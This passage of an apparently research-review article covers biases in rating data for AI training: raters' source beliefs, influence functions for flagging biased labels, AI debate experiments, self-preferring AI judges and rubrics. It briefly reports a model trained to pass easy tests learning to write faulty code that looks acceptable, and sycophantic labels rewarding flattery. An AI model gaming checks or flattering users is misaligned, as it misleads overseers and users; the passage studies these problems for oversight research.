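*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference when about 250 people rated short stories labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. But with roughly 85 people in each group, the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the advice experiment.

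A rater's belief about the source, like a belief about ability, mostly cancels out when both responses come from the same model. Hiding the source matters more when a dataset mixes human and AI answers, when developers compare rival models, and when users rate single replies from a product they know by name.

Raters who aren't told a text's source may still guess it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 230 people rated ten unlabelled poems and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. It argues that people who love a piece of AI-made art tend to think a human made it. The guesses came after the ratings, so liking a poem may have led people to credit a human. The consent form had also told participants that the study was about authorship, which ordinary raters would have less reason to think about.

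Hiding the source can also remove useful information. When an agent still has work to do, as with the self-driving car, raters need representative samples of its behaviour more than they need its identity hidden.

### Independent raters and reference material

Having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers should reduce votes for ones that share the author's misconceptions. No controlled comparison has tested this yet, but one relabelling exercise is suggestive. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, had four people re-judge, without seeing the original choices, pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, whose original raters had written their own prompts. In one random sample of 100 pairs, they preferred the originally rejected response 13 times, and in another, drawn from a different training set, 33 times.

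Some of these reversals are ordinary disagreement, and two of the four were among the paper's authors. None of the original raters judged their own pairs again, so it is unclear how many reversals came from prompt authors' beliefs.

Reference material helps raters rely less on memory. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web and picked out quotations. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker had the lowest confidence, workers who saw only its search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for workers who had to do their own research.

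By a later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Practice had raised the accuracy of unassisted workers on the full set of 1,918 sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The reference answers also came from human raters, though carefully chosen ones, so the study can't detect mistakes that both groups share.

Quotations can correct a rater's false belief that sugar causes hyperactivity, but they do little to change a preference for familiar phrasing. They also can't show whether a user will like a new job, so some researchers want ratings given in hindsight.

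### Auditing for changes in the raters' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing labels after raters have given them, to look for bias caused by the rater's state, including mood and attention during the work, rather than by expectation. They suggest, but have not yet tested, that sustained strain leads raters to favour responses that put off practical advice and validate the user's feelings immediately and without conditions.

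A developer with access to rating records would check whether choices drift during a session or after many prompts about violence or self-harm, and whether many raters' choices change at the same time when the company alters its instructions. If choices stay stable after the developer accounts for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

Outsiders don't have these records, so the proposal includes a test they can run on finished models. They would collect at least five responses to each of 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety questions, and measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. A model shaped by strained raters should validate much more than usual on distressing prompts but respond normally to neutral ones, whereas a model that developers had made friendlier should be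 warmer on all four kinds.

The planned pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. Even a clear difference would show only that the measurements detect a pattern, because the versions also differ in their data and training methods. Researchers would need the rating records or a controlled experiment to trace the pattern to strained raters.

The same records could show a change in expectations, such as raters becoming harsher after they get used to a better model. But ratings can also drift because raters improve. The workers in the study by Jain and colleagues became more accurate over time. Mixing in questions with known answers would help a developer tell improvement from bias. Testing the reward model on fresh labels from the same workforce would not help, because those labels would contain the same shift.

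### Finding biased labels with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how each label affects what a reward model learns. A developer first assembles a small validation set of comparisons they trust. The influence of a training comparison $d$ is then

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the model's error on that comparison and $L_{\text{val}}$ is its error on the trusted set. The gradients ($\nabla$) measure how each error changes with the model's parameters. $H$ describes the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the parameters would move if $d$ had slightly more weight. A positive result means that giving $d$ more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set, so the label on $d$ is suspect. The exact calculation is impractical for a large network, and Min and colleagues use an approximation.

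They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after reversing some labels to favour long or sycophantic responses. The detection score in the table is the chance that a reversed label looks more suspect than an untouched one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show the results if the developer sets the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the reversed labels.

| Planted bias | Labels reversed | Detection score | Untouched labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that were reversed |
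|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.56% | 0.80 | 34% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | 4.17% | 0.71 | 51% | 6% |

The statistical alternatives scored about 0.6 or less. Even so, catching most of the sycophantic labels would require rechecking more than half the dataset. Some of the untouched labels may already have been biased, in which case the last column makes the results look somewhat worse than they are.

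The method is more useful for deciding which labels to check first. The four relabellers examined the 100 most suspect labels in the original data and reversed 47 of those flagged for length and 55 of those flagged for sycophancy, compared with 13 and 33 in the random samples.

The results depend heavily on the trusted set. When it contained good answers that happened to be long, the detection score for length bias fell to 0.20, far worse than guessing, because the method treated labels favouring short answers as suspect. Fifty suitable examples were enough for good results, so a few people's tastes can determine which labels look biased.

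Correcting the flagged labels can also go too far. With the planted sycophancy, reversing the most suspect 6.26% of labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 56% to 72% on comparisons where the better response was not sycophantic. That is higher than the 63% it reached on the original data. But accuracy fell from 74% to 68% on comparisons where the better response was the more agreeable one. Corrections inside the reward model also had difficulty separating unwarranted agreement from legitimate agreement.

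### Debate on controversial claims

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on people with opposing views about COVID-19. They selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks.

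Judges answered a question, took part in three rounds of discussion in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time. All the copies had reference sources. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the discussion, from 448 sessions of each kind.

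| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. They emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, with a 15.2-point advantage over the single adviser, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. These advantages differ mainly because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The test of whether debate worked differently for the two groups was not significant ($p = 0.13$).

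The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy. Their general views on COVID-19 evidently had little effect on whether they judged a specific claim correctly, so the experiment was a mild test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken prior belief.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed a harder one. They wrote specific claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, each depending on a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and about half of the participants began with the wrong broader belief.

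Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$), while a single adviser made no significant difference. However, with about 100 people per condition, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. When the researchers instead asked about a related claim after the debate, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is uncertain whether people had revised the broader belief.

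### Correcting a belief or trusting the assistant

An assistant that corrects beliefs should help when it is right and do little harm when it is wrong. If raters just trust it, their accuracy will depend on the assistant's. This happened with the single adviser in the COVID-19 study. When it argued for the truth, 75% of judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer, but when it argued for a falsehood, 51% of those who had started out right abandoned the right answer.

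Debate was better than a single adviser at keeping judges from abandoning correct beliefs. Among judges who were initially right and highly confident, 13% ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 27% after talking to a single adviser. Among those who were initially wrong and highly confident, debate corrected 33% and the single adviser corrected 42%, but this difference could easily be chance. Most of debate's measured advantage therefore came from judges who already had the right answer.

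The fact-checking study compared nine kinds of help. When workers saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts as well as its evidence, they were right 86% of the time on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, up from 71% without help. On sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than workers without help. When workers saw only the evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had misjudged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant.

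Warnings that the assistant could be mistaken did not prevent this. As workers became more skilled, seeing the assistant's verdicts and confidence reduced their overall accuracy on the hard sentences. A one-round written debate neither helped nor hurt, and some workers may have ignored it. The judges in the COVID-19 study could question the debaters, which may partly explain the difference.

AI-written critiques are also a form of advice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which CriticGPT, a model that points out errors, did better than individual people. Teams that combined people with the model did no better than the model alone. Jain and colleagues got better results by using an AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise taking a majority vote of people who were shown its evidence. This method was accurate 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker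 alone and 89.3% for the same method when the people had no evidence. The people with evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for some of the two-point difference between the versions with and without evidence.

### AI judges and familiar text

Using AI judges avoids the influence of a particular human rater's beliefs but introduces other biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and others in which AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges could easily predict. This held for any predictable text, including other models' writing. An AI judge may therefore favour its own answers simply because it can easily predict them.

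*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) found a related preference for familiar knowledge. If an instruction concerns a well-known saying, a judge may choose a response that explains the saying in the usual way over one that does what the user asked. Training a judge on 8,504 extra pairs in which the wrong answer had qualities that judges tend to like made it more resistant to such mistakes. Someone has to notice a preference before a judge can be trained against it in this way.

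Hiding names removes only part of the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions and favoured their own even without names. Showing the names reduced this self-preference by about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference without names after adjusting for quality and for how strict each judge was. Its judges evaluated selections made by themselves and other models, which contained no model's writing style. The two results are compatible if judges respond to style, though the first could also arise if each model uses the same idea of what a medical answer should contain when writing and when judging.

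*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that mislabeling which model wrote a text shifted judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Developers can easily remove a model's name, but its style is harder to remove. The procedure in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) strips out each model's typical formatting and wording only "where possible".

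### Does post-training strengthen the taste for predictable text?

Post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer such writing, AI judges would reward the loss of variety that training causes. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in September 2026 with two open model families of 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each stage write short stories and then judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They fitted the judges' choices with

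$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability that the judge picks story $x$ as better than story $y$, and $\ell$ is a story's length. The surprise score $s$ is the average negative log-probability of the story's tokens under a base model, so a low score means predictable text. A negative $b$ means the judge prefers the more predictable story.

| Judge family | $b$ for the base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
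|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | not used |

The models' writing changed much more than their judging. As measured by a base model from the other family, stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7–9% less surprising, and stories by the trained Zephyr models were 24–25% less surprising. But no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

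The study can't rule out an increase of up to about 3 points for a typical pair, or 5 for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model favoured the predictable story by about 2 points in a typical pair, so that preference could have doubled without the study detecting it. The experiment also used just ten writing prompts and no large models.

The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so it is hard to tell whether a judge prefers predictable writing or the other qualities that training adds. The researchers tried to make better pairs from a single model, but several of the less predictable stories contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable one better in six. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of typicality bias in human raters has the same weakness.

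### What AI judges inherit from people

An AI judge could pick up human expectations from its pretraining text, from human ratings in later training, or from another AI judge's ratings. The experiment on literary style suggests that judges have picked up at least one such expectation. AI judges chose the AI's passage 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% of the time with correct labels, a drop of about 20 points, compared with 7.5 points among people. The judges may have learned from human writing that AI prose is inferior, but the experiment didn't test where the attitude came from.

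OLMo-2 leaned towards predictable stories before any post-training, so human ratings can't have caused that preference. But training directly on ratings can pass on the raters' point of view. In *Hope vs. Hate*, models trained on labels from different political groups kept some of the differences between those groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the possibility that GPT-4o, which provided the preference ratings for Tulu 3, passed on habits from its own raters.

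A judge that learns directly from biased labels is therefore likely to inherit the bias, but none of these studies traced a particular human expectation through a general-purpose judge into another model. An experimenter could do so by training two judges on labels from raters known to hold opposite beliefs, then using each judge to train a fresh copy of the same model.

Instructing an AI judge to hold a belief doesn't make it judge like a person who holds it. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, it was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, while the people were right 70.1% of the time, so it evidently didn't make all of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges false beliefs in their instructions, and debate did not reliably remove them. Accuracy rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2.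 Some judges may just have been following the instruction to hold the belief.

### Automatic checks and written rubrics

A test that runs a program gives the same result regardless of how the code looks, who wrote it, or how confidently it is explained. But the person who writes the test has to predict how a bad program will fail. Suppose a program gives the wrong result for 1% of inputs. If the developer tests it on 50 inputs drawn at random from real use, it has about a 60% chance of passing them all. If it fails only on names with accents, and the developer doesn't think to include one, it will pass no matter how many tests there are.

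Training then favours any output that passes the check. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for programs that passed the two easiest tests, and it learned to write faulty code that looked acceptable. Adding an automatic stage also doesn't remove the influence of earlier ratings. Tulu 3 learned from preference comparisons before its final stage, which rewards correct answers, and that stage began with a value model built from a reward model trained on preferences.

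Rubrics extend this approach to answers that no program can check, but a judge still has to apply them. The AI judges in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* use a rubric that rewards relevance, correctness, clarity and conciseness, which suits a reader who wants a quick answer better than one who wants a full explanation. The social-harmony rubric that Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated even rewarded responses that avoided correcting the user.

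Changing one word in the question can reverse a judge's preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their judges to compare real stories with versions that had the same words in random order. Zephyr's judge after supervised fine-tuning chose the real story 88% of the time when asked which was "better", but only 13% of the time when asked which was "more creative". The researchers suspect that it took "creative" to mean "unusual". A designer who expected the judge to interpret the word as readers do, and trained a model on its ratings, would have rewarded the model for writing nonsense.

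Other people can read a rubric and object to it before training begins, which they can't do with a rater's private expectations. But a rubric can only score what someone has managed to write down. For example, a rubric for a worried patient's question might award a point for each of four medical facts. A reply that included all four but frightened the patient into stopping a necessary medicine would get full marks unless the designer had thought to forbid that. Reviewers who read some of the highest-scoring replies without the rubric might notice the problem, much as a few of OpenAI's testers noticed that the new GPT-4o "felt" slightly off.
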